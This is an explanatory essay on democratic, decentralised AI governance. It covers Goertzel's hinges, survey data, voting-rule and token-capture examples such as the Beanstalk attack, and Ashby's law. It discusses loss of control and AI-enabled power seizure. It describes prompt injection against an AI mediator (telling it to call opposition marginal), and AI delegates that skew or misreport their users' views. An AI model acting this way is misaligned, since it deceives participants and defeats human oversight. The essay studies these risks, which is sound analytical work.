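# Can democratic, decentralised governance of advanced AI make the transition to AGI safer?

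## The claim, its origin and the words it depends on

In democratic, decentralised governance of advanced AI, a network of people, organisations and AI systems decides who may build, use or switch off the most capable systems, and no single owner controls the network. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that handles novel, complex problems about as well as people or better. Supporters think this form of governance would make the arrival of AGI safer. Their argument starts from shocks, which are sudden disturbances that existing routines cannot handle, such as a large AI-enabled attack or an unexpected jump in what AI can do. If one agency holds the only off-switch and misjudges the danger, nobody else can correct the mistake. A society in which many parties can act has more independent ways to respond, or more "degrees of freedom", a term borrowed from mechanics.

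Opponents argue that such a network would act too slowly in an emergency because broad participation takes time. They also argue that each extra party with real power is one more that can make a fatal mistake, and that a small group may take over the network while decisions still appear to be shared, which political scientists call capture.

Both sides could be partly right. The answer depends heavily on which danger is meant, how fast it arrives and what the network shares.

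### AGI, the transition and four risks

The Millennium Project, an international think tank for futures research, has run the longest inquiry into this question. Its *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which serves limited purposes. Its demanding definition of AGI also requires a system to learn, edit its own code and act autonomously. It places superintelligence beyond AGI, as a system that would have its own purposes and escape human understanding and control.

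The transition is the period in which AI passes from narrow systems to AGI and society adjusts. Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology official at the United Nations, told the project that he expects no single moment of arrival, because people will keep revising what they count as merely "smart AI". If he is right, a law that takes effect "once AGI exists" would have no clear trigger.

Four risks recur in the debate. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own ends and people can no longer correct or stop it. The second is misuse, in which people remain in control of the system and use it to do harm. In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel imagines a small group making a lethal pathogen with an AGI only a tenth as capable as the world's leading one. The third is a seizure of power, in which a company, government or faction uses its control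 of AI so that elections, courts and rivals can no longer check it. Erwu Liu of Tongji University in China warned the Millennium Project that some steps towards AGI could concentrate power in this way. The fourth is social disruption too fast to absorb, as when machines replace human work before a country has another way to support its people. Goertzel writes that rich countries might pay everyone a basic income, but he asks who would pay it in the Central African Republic.

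A measure that lowers one of these risks can raise another. For example, if a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, no single group can monopolise it, but terrorists can also get it.

### How fast the change might come

Much of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then even better at building the next ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion". In a slow takeoff this process takes years, which gives institutions time to watch and adapt, while in a fast one it takes months, days or less. Goertzel (2004) reports in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought the most likely course was a jump from near-human to superhuman ability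 within hours or minutes.

A toy model makes clear why speed matters to the case for distribution. Let C be a developer's capability and suppose that it grows at the rate

dC/dt = k·Cᵖ

where k sets the pace and p measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Take k = 1 per year and two developers, the second about five weeks (a tenth of a year) behind the first. If p = 1, growth is exponential. The leader is then about 10% ahead and stays about 10% ahead indefinitely, so the second developer remains a useful check on the first. If p = 2 and the leader starts at C = 1, the leader again begins 10% ahead, but is twice as capable after 0.9 of a year and eleven times as capable after 0.99. At one year the formula runs to infinity, which no real system can do, so the model breaks down before then. The lesson survives: with strong enough feedback, a lead of weeks can turn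 several centres of power into one. Researchers dispute what the real value of p is.

Advocates of distribution have recognised this difficulty. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) proposed a community of AGIs with similar ethics that could correct any member that went astray. They conceded that such a community offers no protection if one member suddenly starts advancing much faster than the rest while its values change. Their partial answer was that a single member might struggle to take over the others' resources before they reacted, which again depends on how much time they have.

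### Who decides, and how many

"Democratic" and "decentralised" are often used together, but governance can be one without the other. It is democratic when the people affected have an effective say in it, and decentralised when several centres can decide and act independently.

| | Democratic | Not democratic |
|---|---|---|
| **Centralised** | A national AI agency answerable to a parliament | One secret project |
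| **Decentralised** | A federated public network, for instance public institutes in many countries that share models while each answers to its own voters | Competing private laboratories, each answerable to its investors |

The argument from degrees of freedom concerns the rows of this table. Competing laboratories can respond to a shock in several independent ways even though the public has no vote in any of them, while an agency under a parliament gives the public a say but is a single point of failure. The fear that someone will seize power concerns both rows and columns, since a ruler may be unaccountable, unrivalled or both. The federated network looks like the best of the four, but spreading its computers around the world is not enough to make it so. If members vote in proportion to the money they have put in, a few rich ones may decide for everybody.

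It also matters what a society distributes. At least five things can be shared out separately:

- Development, meaning who writes and trains the systems. Open-source projects such as the operating system Linux invite anyone to contribute; a closed laboratory does not.
- Access to finished models, which can range from a paid service that the developer may withdraw to open weights that it cannot call back.
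- Computing power, which can sit in a few very large data centres or on many ordinary machines.
- Rules of use. Goertzel and Pitt point to New Zealand, where in 2007 the police invited the public to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki before parliament saw it.
- Emergency decisions, above all the decision to stop a system.

Computing power can be centralised while access to it is distributed. One proposal in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) would gather the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of internationally supervised centres and give every country in the treaty the same right to use them. People can also agree that an emergency power should exist without settling who should hold it. In the same study, 70% of respondents scoring design ideas for a UN agency gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to an ability to turn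 off an AGI, by human action or automatically, if it breaks its operating rules. One respondent warned that human error could trigger the switch or an attacker could exploit it.

### The history of the idea

The democratic part of the claim is older than the decentralised part. In *The Prometheus Project* (1968), the physicist Gerald Feinberg expected machines smarter than people within decades and asked what purpose those machines should serve. Ben Goertzel, who found the book as a boy in the 1970s, recalls that Feinberg wanted the United Nations to spread computers around the world so that people could vote on that purpose.

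Goertzel later became the most persistent advocate of decentralised AGI. In a 2026 interview that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said he had come to this view in the early days of the web. The internet had no central controller, and he thought AI should likewise consist of nodes on machines all over the world, coordinating without an owner.

In the 2004 essay, he set out two options. "AI Buddha" would be free to improve itself under broad ethical principles, while "AI Big Brother" would be a dictator that kept the peace and stopped people from creating dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred the first, but by 2011 he was seriously considering a milder version of the second. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) sketched a system somewhat more intelligent than people, which would have access to worldwide surveillance and control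 a large force of robots. It would block dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to create superintelligence safely, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. An academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, followed in 2012. The Singularity is the point at which AI-driven change outruns human understanding.

Goertzel's Nanny would be extremely centralised, but he proposed giving it a strong inhibition against any action that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. This falls short of an effective say, because the machine would estimate what the majority wanted and nobody would vote. *Nanny AI*, an entry on the AI risk discussion site LessWrong, also records the view of Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems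 of building a safe superintelligence.

Goertzel based his argument for the Nanny on three premises: nobody can halt technology, small groups can do ever more damage with ever fewer resources, and people are losing the ability to monitor it all. An advocate of decentralisation could accept all three, and in his 2026 essay Goertzel relies on something close to the first and third when he dismisses plans for a global pause. Choosing between one guardian and many therefore requires a further judgement about whether to trust a single powerful system more than a crowd.

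The 2012 paper with Pitt leans towards open development. It argues against trusting self-appointed elites, "even if they are genuine saints", and predicts that many outside readers of the code would find flaws that a closed team would miss. It also argues that secrecy offers poor protection, because outsiders can seize a secret project by force, its leaders can be subverted and a member can defect. But it warns that terrorists could copy an open project and adapt it for their own use. It offers some reassurance that terrorist groups had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print, but says it is unclear how far that reassurance extends. It describes the preference for openness as intuitive and says the balance of risks cannot be calculated rigorously. The paper is also cautious about democracy. It argues that most people have neither the time nor the wish to settle the details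 of policy, so an AGI might act on a profile of each citizen's beliefs and consult the citizen on contentious questions.

Over the following decade the idea led to an organisation, SingularityNET, which Goertzel leads. Since 2017 it has developed a platform where AI programs from different makers trade data and services without a central owner. In a 2024 book he described early AGI systems, narrow AIs and groups of people joining in a "global brain", and expected that network, rather than any single machine, to become superintelligent.

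The 2026 essay is his most careful statement. He now denies that decentralisation is safe in itself and makes the answer depend on seven conditions, which he calls hinges:

- Chokepoint: whether the first AGI needs a giant computer that governments can find and watch, or runs on scattered everyday hardware.
- Observability: whether people can tell what a near-AGI is doing, including whether it has rewritten its own code.
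- Takeoff: whether self-improvement speeds up steadily or in a sudden leap.
- Forkability: whether one group can copy the system and run it alone.
- Lead-scaling: whether a large shared network keeps pulling ahead of breakaway copies.
- Offence and defence: whether an early advantage in AI helps attackers or defenders more.
- Stewardship: whether those in charge want what is good for people and are competent enough to bring it about.

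The list is useful even to a reader who rejects Goertzel's conclusion, since it sets out what would have to be true for him to be right. He concludes that all seven favour survival under one design, in which Hyperon, his own AGI framework, runs on ASI Chain, a blockchain his colleagues are building. This part of his argument is weaker, because he supports most of the seven verdicts by describing what the design should do and offers no test of a working AGI. The first verdict, that no chokepoint will exist, holds only if Hyperon or something like it reaches AGI on ordinary hardware before a company does so in a giant data centre. Goertzel names three weak points: an attacker may need only a brief lead in one field such as biology, a determined state might rebuild the network's advantages outside it, and protection against capture remains unsolved.

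Goertzel is also recommending the project he leads, and says so. Shapira put the market value of the project's cryptocurrency, the ASI token, at $541 million, and Goertzel explained that subscriptions to future systems on the network would create demand for the token. His interest in the project is a good reason to want someone else to assess how well Hyperon meets the seven conditions, though it doesn't make the conditions wrong.

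### What a panel thought in late 2023

The Millennium Project collected other opinions between 15 November and 31 December 2023 through a Real-Time Delphi, an online questionnaire in which participants read one another's comments and could revise their answers until the deadline. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. In one question, participants rated how effective it would be for AGI to emerge in a decentralised way, owned by no one, through many developers "like SingularityNet". The other questions covered four rival models. The percentages and averages below are calculated from the published counts, and the averages are on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

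| Model | Raters | High or very high | Even | Low or very low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, firms, academics and NGOs, assisted by narrow AIs | 179 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.4 |
| UN AGI agency sharing tasks with existing agencies | 184 | 46% | 29% | 24% | 3.3 |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 187 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 3.3 |
| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 41% | 33% | 26% | 3.2 |
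| Powerful chips in a few supervised centres | 180 | 42% | 23% | 36% | 3.1 |

(The Millennium Project's own summary gives 51% and 47% for the first two rows, because it adds figures after rounding them.)

The ownerless model's rating fell in the middle of a narrow range. Even in a random sample of this size, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the five-point gap between first and third place means little. This sample was not random, because the think tank's national branches and contacts recruited the panel and people chose whether to answer. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. The question used SingularityNET as its example, and Goertzel had been among the experts consulted in the study's first phase. He later wrote one of the five scenarios for the third phase, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial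 General Intelligence*. Participants also rated each model separately, so one person could approve of both the UN agency and the ownerless network.

Such a panel can show that interested people take an idea seriously and why, but not what the public thinks, let alone which model would work. The comments are more informative than the scores. Several participants predicted that decentralised AGI would happen whatever governments did, which doesn't mean they endorsed it. One foresaw a class division between many free and trustworthy AGIs with no individual power and numerous corporate or state-backed ones with a great deal. Another objected that "no ownership means no accountability". This objection concerns the difference between "decentralised" and "democratic", because the question described a decentralised system without specifying whether anyone affected by it would have a say.

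### Who decides in late 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now make most of the important decisions about them, such as what to train and when to release it. This puts frontier AI mainly in the cell of competing private laboratories. Two leading laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published ideas for changing this, which Goertzel summarises in order to attack them. Anthropic wants to preserve an option to slow or pause development, with laboratories in several countries able to verify that the others have stopped. OpenAI wants a stronger federal safety institution in the United States, whose evaluators would assess frontier models but have no power to approve or block them. The Millennium Project notes that AGI has no dedicated global regime like those for nuclear energy and civil aviation.

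Public authorities have some power over AI developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, impose fines and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the European market. In the United States, some of the binding rules come from individual states. California, where several of the companies are based, has since January required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but the developers still decide whether to release a model.

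## How a network of people and AIs would make decisions

Suppose a federated network of laboratories and public institutes has a new model almost ready for release. In the last round of tests, evaluators discover that it can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls water treatment plants. Attackers could use it to cut off a city's water, but the engineers who protect the plants could use it to find the flaws first. The network can release the model to everyone, give it only to vetted defenders, or withhold it.

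The decision has six steps. Researchers and companies have tried parts of several of them, though mostly on questions with far less at stake.

| Step | What people do | What AIs could do | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Decide which question to ask and which answers to allow | Watch test results and raise the alarm | Whoever frames the question leaves out an option |
| Information | Report what the model can do and how exposed the plants are | Repeat tests, summarise and translate findings | The developer knows far more than anyone else |
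| Deliberation | Exchange reasons and reconsider | Draft joint statements or speak for absent members | An AI misstates what people think |
| Aggregation | Choose a voting rule and vote | Count votes, predict them or cast them | Someone buys or fakes votes |
| Execution | Hold the keys to the model | Enforce limits on its use | Software carries out a fraudulent decision |
| Appeal | Challenge the decision and review it | Compare the decision with the evidence | Nobody checks, or the model is already public |

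### Who sets the agenda

A monitoring AI could raise an alarm as soon as a test score crossed a threshold. People would still have to decide in advance what the threshold is and who can put questions to the members. If a developer alone controlled the agenda, it could ask members how the model should refuse requests for hacking help without ever asking them whether to release the model.

Companies have kept that control in the best-known experiments with public participation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the most widely supported rules. It found that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and was about as good at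 language and mathematics. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules of its commercial model, Claude.

OpenAI also began in 2023, when it paid 10 teams to design procedures for public participation. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found that the teams shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and recommended looking outside the technology industry for other forms of participation. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it deferred some other proposals and set aside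 the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI presents such feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control.

Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that this kind of input is not control, because the company has already decided where to accept it. They expect the public interest to clash often with investors' interests, for example over how to source and filter training data, and think that tens of billions of dollars of investment will then determine the company's priorities, whatever its legal structure. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, makes the same complaint about the Anthropic exercise and calls it little more than "market research". It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, but would not do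 this today because legislation is so slow.

The participants had some influence, since their answers changed some rules, but they could not raise a question the company had not asked or overrule its answer. In the water example, members would have control only if they could put the release on the agenda themselves and the developer had to obey the result. Lazar and Pascal want democratic publics to decide first whether anyone should build AGI at all. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. This precedent is encouraging but weak, because far less money and military advantage depended on cloning.

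### Who knows enough to decide

The developer may want to release the model, and it knows more about the model than other members do because it ran the tests. Members can reduce this advantage by having an outside team repeat the tests. But the most convincing evidence of danger would be a working attack on a water plant, which the network cannot circulate. A few cleared specialists would have to see it, and everyone else would have to trust them. An AI could examine the evidence in confidence and answer members' questions, but members would then have to trust the AI.

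People affected by a decision often know things that specialists miss. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, cite the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. The old system weighed time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. After public consultations with patients and doctors, officials adopted a ten-variable formula that both groups praised, though the process took 20 years. In the water example, the operator of a small rural plant might know that the plant must shut down to install a software repair, which no test of the model would reveal.

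### AI as a mediator

The Habermas Machine helps people with different opinions find common ground. Members of a small group write down what they think. One language model then drafts a set of joint statements, for instance 32, and a second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the system drafts new statements and selects again.

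Its developers at Google DeepMind reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) that their 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The majority who preferred the AI's version was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The first drafts gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism the machine gave minority opinions more weight than that. Tessler and colleagues note that designers could deliberately favour minorities by changing the voting rule, so somebody has to decide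 how much protection a minority should get.

A popular statement may not help the network decide anything. Every member could endorse "protect water supplies while supporting defenders" and still disagree about who should get the model. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes a philosophical objection to Volpe: a system that optimises for consensus may hinder free discussion, and Habermas never argued that deliberation should be arranged to produce consensus.

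Participants can also attack a mediator through prompt injection, which means submitting text that a language model treats as an instruction. A company that wanted open release could end its contribution by telling the mediator to describe all opposition as marginal. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks with data from a 2023 British deliberation, varying the balance of opinion and the attackers' rhetoric. Gudiño-Rosero also tested a defence that combines an injection detector, a structured record of opinions and further training, and reports that reasoning makes the models more robust. An attacker who finds a phrase that works on a language model can use it in every group that relies on that model, though human mediators can also be biased or bribed.

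### AI as a delegate

A mediator still needs people to turn up, read and write. On Habermolt, a public website, each user has an AI agent that can take part in their absence. The agent interviews its user, stores what it learns as text, and at regular intervals joins debates it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion, may propose a joint statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. Users can correct any of this later.

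*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) analysed the site when it had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents produced on their own scored an average of 0.745 against others in the same debate, while opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions and cannot isolate the cause of the difference, but it is consistent with the suspicion that a language model fills gaps in its knowledge of a person with its own usual view.

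Shared habits of this kind matter more than the number of mistakes. Suppose that 60% of the members oppose open release. If their delegates misreport the views of a random fifth of all members, the count shows 56% opposed, and the opponents still win. If the delegates instead misreport only a fifth of the opponents, the count shows 48% opposed, and the opponents lose. The delegates in the second case make fewer errors, 12% rather than 20%, but all their errors favour the same side. These are correlated errors, which several nodes make together because they share data, training or information. Low and colleagues discuss 2025 work by Jarrett and colleagues, which defines a faithful delegate as one that leads to the same collective outcome as the person would have. Only the first set of delegates meets that standard.

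Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues tested individual predictions more directly. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between two policies at a time from a list of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and asked them to predict others. The models did better than a rule that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing people Bolsonaro's. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of answers also gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone.

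That rule is a low standard for a delegate with a binding vote. The models, which include GPT-3.5, are several generations old, so current ones may well predict better. But the water question would be hard for any model, because few members have expressed a view on anything like it.

Members might also mislead their own delegates. Someone who wants access for vetted defenders could claim to want a total ban, hoping to pull a compromise towards one. A delegate that reproduced every stated preference perfectly would also reproduce this exaggeration. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses the problem with game theory, treating what people reveal to their AI as a strategic choice.

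### Choosing the voting rule

Even with honest members and accurate delegates, the result depends on how the network counts. Suppose that 100 members rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Release to everyone | Vetted defenders | Withhold |
| 35 | Withhold | Vetted defenders | Release to everyone |
| 25 | Vetted defenders | Either of the others | Either of the others |

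If only first choices count, open release wins with 40 votes. If the network compares the options two at a time, access for vetted defenders beats open release by 60 to 40. It also beats withholding by at least 65 to 35 if the comparison treats every ballot fairly, because only the 35 members who put withholding first prefer it to vetted access. The Habermas Machine and Habermolt both use the Schulze method, which always picks the option that beats every other one-to-one, if there is one.

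An AI that counts the votes need not cause trouble as long as people choose the rule for counting them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested this with one rule that adds up everybody's scores and another that picks the option that is least bad for the unhappiest member. When the researchers specified the rule, every model found the right winner in every trial. When they let the models choose the rule, Claude's and Qwen's choices moved towards the results that adding up scores would give. GPT's choices moved away from those results in one experiment and hardly changed in the other.

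If most members would gain a little from open release while a few towns could lose their water, these two rules would give opposite answers. A network that simply asked its AI to work out what the members want would therefore let the choice of AI supplier affect the outcome. Some researchers want to give AI a larger part in this step. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which Talmon and colleagues discuss AI that helps voters find suitable proxies and even designs voting rules. Members would at least need to approve a rule designed by AI before they knew whom it favoured.

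### How a small group can capture the vote

Many blockchain projects already make decisions through a network without a central owner. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, members vote with tradable tokens, usually one vote per token, and software can carry out the result automatically. Anyone can formally take part, but a few large holders often decide the outcome. In 2022, the blockchain data firm Chainalysis examined ten major organisations of this kind and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power.

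Low turnout makes control even cheaper. Shapira gave the ASI token's market value as $541 million. If the network decided by token vote and holders of 10% of the tokens normally took part, a buyer would need slightly more than another 10% to outvote them, which would cost about $54 million at the same price. Buying that many tokens would push the price up, and alarmed holders might start voting. But a government or large company could afford to pay several times as much for control of an AGI.

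An attacker may be able to win a vote with borrowed money. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, let its depositors vote in proportion to their deposits, and its emergency procedure allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out a proposal one day after its submission. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets, waited a day, and borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The attacker deposited the money, gained more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal and repaid the loans, all within the software's rules. The project lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept more than $75 million.

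Giving each person one vote would remove the advantage of wealth, but it would reward fake identities, and AI makes it easy to run thousands of plausible ones. Compromises between voting by person and voting by tokens have the same weakness. Suppose a member's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so a holder of a million tokens gets 1,000 votes. The holder could spread the tokens over 100 false accounts and get 100 votes from each, or 10,000 in all. Any rule that gives large holders less than a proportional share of votes gives them a reason to split their tokens like this, unless the network can verify identities.

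Goertzel accepts that large holders can capture a vote weighted by tokens. The safeguards he plans for ASI Chain include weighting votes by reputation and setting constitutional limits on what members may decide. Reputation weighting would probably have stopped the Beanstalk attacker, whose borrowed deposits had no history. It gives less protection against someone patient, who could vote responsibly on minor matters for years and then betray the network once. The threat of losing a good reputation deters cheating only if the reputation is worth more than what the cheater could gain, and control of an AGI could be worth more than any reputation. AI agents would also make this strategy easier, since one owner could run many of them and let each build up a good record.

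Constitutional limits can rule out the worst decisions in advance. If Beanstalk had barred any vote from transferring its main assets, or made new depositors wait a month before voting, this attack would have failed. But Beanstalk already had two safeguards, the large majority required and the one-day wait, and the attacker satisfied both. Rules also need someone to interpret and amend them, and a group that can change the network's software can change its constitution, even if the written rules forbid it.

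A constitution also cannot easily stop a member from leaving. In 2024 SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and agreed to merge their tokens. Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025. Fetch.ai accused it of converting and selling a large number of tokens intended for its community, which Ocean denied, and the dispute escalated to public accusations and threats of legal action. The alliance was a commercial partnership and had never claimed to govern a dangerous technology. Still, its members included Goertzel's organisation, SingularityNET, and sharing a token did not give them a way that both sides trusted to settle a serious dispute.

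### Goertzel's ladder

If the members vote to give the model to vetted defenders, somebody still has to check who qualifies and stop anyone who misuses it. Asking the whole network about every request would be impractical. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, proposes a ladder on which more parties have to agree as the possible harm increases:

1. A single node handles low-risk tasks on its own.
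2. A small committee reviews tasks of moderate risk that involve several nodes.
3. For high-impact tasks that draw on knowledge from across the network, a minimum number of nodes must take part before the system will combine that knowledge.
4. Tasks that could contribute to a catastrophe need a broad quorum and a review by the network's governing institutions.

A plant engineer's request to check the password settings on one pump would stay on the first rung, while a request for a working attack on a city's water supply would go to the fourth. Goertzel wants each quorum to reflect the knowledge its task requires. If a task draws on biology, chemistry, security and ethics, a minimum number of reputable nodes from each field would have to agree, as would independent validators and a governance quorum. This is better than a random committee because people who understand pumps and people who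 understand hacking would both have to consent.

The hard part is deciding which rung a task belongs on. An attacker could split an attack into twenty harmless-looking requests, each of which a single node might answer without consulting anyone. Goertzel acknowledges that a properly authorised group can also ask for something harmful, and that a quorum offers no protection if somebody can fake it. He therefore adds task screening, limits on the number of requests and checks against fake identities. The ladder is still a design, and no trial has yet shown how often it would put a dangerous task on too low a rung.

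Its fourth and top rung also depends on an institution that does not exist. After explaining the technical protections, Goertzel jokes that the project still needs "a few other small things", including working decentralised human governance for the period between AGI and superintelligence. This is a large concession, because the fourth rung sends the most dangerous decisions to that kind of governance.

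### What people can delegate to an AI

Legislatures have long faced a similar problem with expert agencies. They give an agency power over medicines or air pollution because it knows more than they do, and for the same reason they struggle to tell whether it is doing its job. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law to suggest when people might hand decisions about AI to an AI:

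- The task should have a specific and limited purpose.
- People should supply a clear guiding principle, as Congress must when it gives power to an agency.
- Some matters may be too important to delegate, or may require very explicit permission and close human oversight.
- The AI should give reasons and follow a set procedure, so that reviewers can check its work even if they could not have done it themselves.
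- Affected people should be able to comment, and the AI should have to address what they say.

Caputo applies this to the thresholds at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation. An AI could research and propose a threshold under clear guidance, and an accountable person could accept or reject it. In the water example, an AI could choose which tests to run first and recommend a score above which release needs a vote, but the members would still decide on the release itself.

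Delegation may be hard to keep within such limits. Lazar and Pascal fear that if AGI carries out tasks much better than people, governments will be tempted to let it choose the tasks and eventually set society's priorities. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, also warn against adding another layer of AI supervision every time AI agents cause a problem. They want people to lead the audits, and to define and record each agent's goals so that responsibility can still be traced to somebody.

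### Appeal

A town that thinks its water supply is at risk should be able to challenge the release before reviewers who took no part in the original decision. Courts often lack the knowledge to say whether an agency's technical judgement was right. As Caputo explains, they can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, and they can reject a justification invented afterwards. Reviewers could check an AI's decisions in the same way, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually make AI decisions easier to check than those of human officials, but calls the whole analysis preliminary.

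Human review also works only if people do it. Habermolt sends its users a weekly email that highlights the action by their agent most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and people care less about a debate on an experimental website than about a decision on their drinking water. But the result agrees with a broader warning by Lazar and Pascal, who conclude from decades of research on automation that relying on people to step in at critical moments is "a doomed project". One response would be to give named reviewers the time and the duty to examine a sample of decisions, instead of waiting for complaints.

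The options also differ in how far an appeal can undo them. The network can later release a model it has withheld, and it can cut off vetted defenders who use the model through a service it controls. It cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so it has to hear objections to open release before anyone publishes the model.

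## How independent decision-makers help a society absorb shocks

In the water example, the network knew the danger and could vote on it. Many shocks of the transition will probably be unforeseen, and the case for having many decision-makers is strongest for these. Different shocks need different responses, and one authority can prepare only a limited number. Independent bodies can try several at once and copy whatever works. A society with more such bodies should therefore survive more kinds of shock, including unforeseen ones.

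### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The first step of this argument rests on a theorem from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a 1956 textbook by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby on control in machines, animals and organisations. A regulator, in Ashby's sense, is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady when disturbances occur, such as a thermostat or a government agency. The outcome depends on both the disturbance and the regulator's response. The theorem assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes.

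Take four disturbances, two responses and four possible outcomes, w to z:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | w | x |
| Disturbance 2 | x | w |
| Disturbance 3 | y | z |
| Disturbance 4 | z | y |

The regulator can get outcome w from the first disturbance by choosing A and from the second by choosing B. It cannot get w from the other two, because w already appears once in each column and the assumption rules out repeats within a column. At best, it can limit the four disturbances to two outcomes.

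The general proof is the same. An outcome can appear only once in each of the R columns, one per response, so it can cover at most R disturbances. D disturbances therefore require at least D/R outcomes. A regulator with 8 responses that faces 64 disturbances cannot limit the results to fewer than 8 outcomes. To get the same good outcome every time, it would need 64 responses.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives a version in logarithms that also allows for passive protection:

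V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D), V(R) and V(E) measure the variety of disturbances, responses and outcomes, and K is the variety that buffers absorb before anyone has to make a decision. If each doubling counts as one unit, 64 disturbances have a variety of 6 and 8 responses have a variety of 3, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 3, which means at least 8 outcomes. A water company might store enough water to make half the distinctions between attacks irrelevant. Then K = 1, and the minimum falls to 4 outcomes with no additional decision-makers.

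Independent decision-makers have more possible combined responses than a single decision-maker does. Suppose that each of six water companies can either keep a suspect AI tool running or switch it off. If they choose separately, they have 2⁶ = 64 combined responses. If a head office makes one choice for all six, it has only two, and the 64 disturbances lead to at least 32 outcomes. Advocates call the six separate choices "degrees of freedom".

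The law of requisite variety is narrower than it first appears. Its main assumption rules out general remedies, yet disconnecting an infected computer stops many kinds of malicious software. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law is "a limited tautology" and that people who treat it as a fact about the world may overlook effective methods of control. The law also counts outcomes without accounting for their severity, even though eight minor inconveniences are better than one catastrophe.

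Decision-makers with enough possible responses can still choose the wrong ones. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) point out in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* that ten actions can be matched to ten situations in 3,628,800 ways. Six companies that panic have 64 combined responses, and most of them may be wrong.

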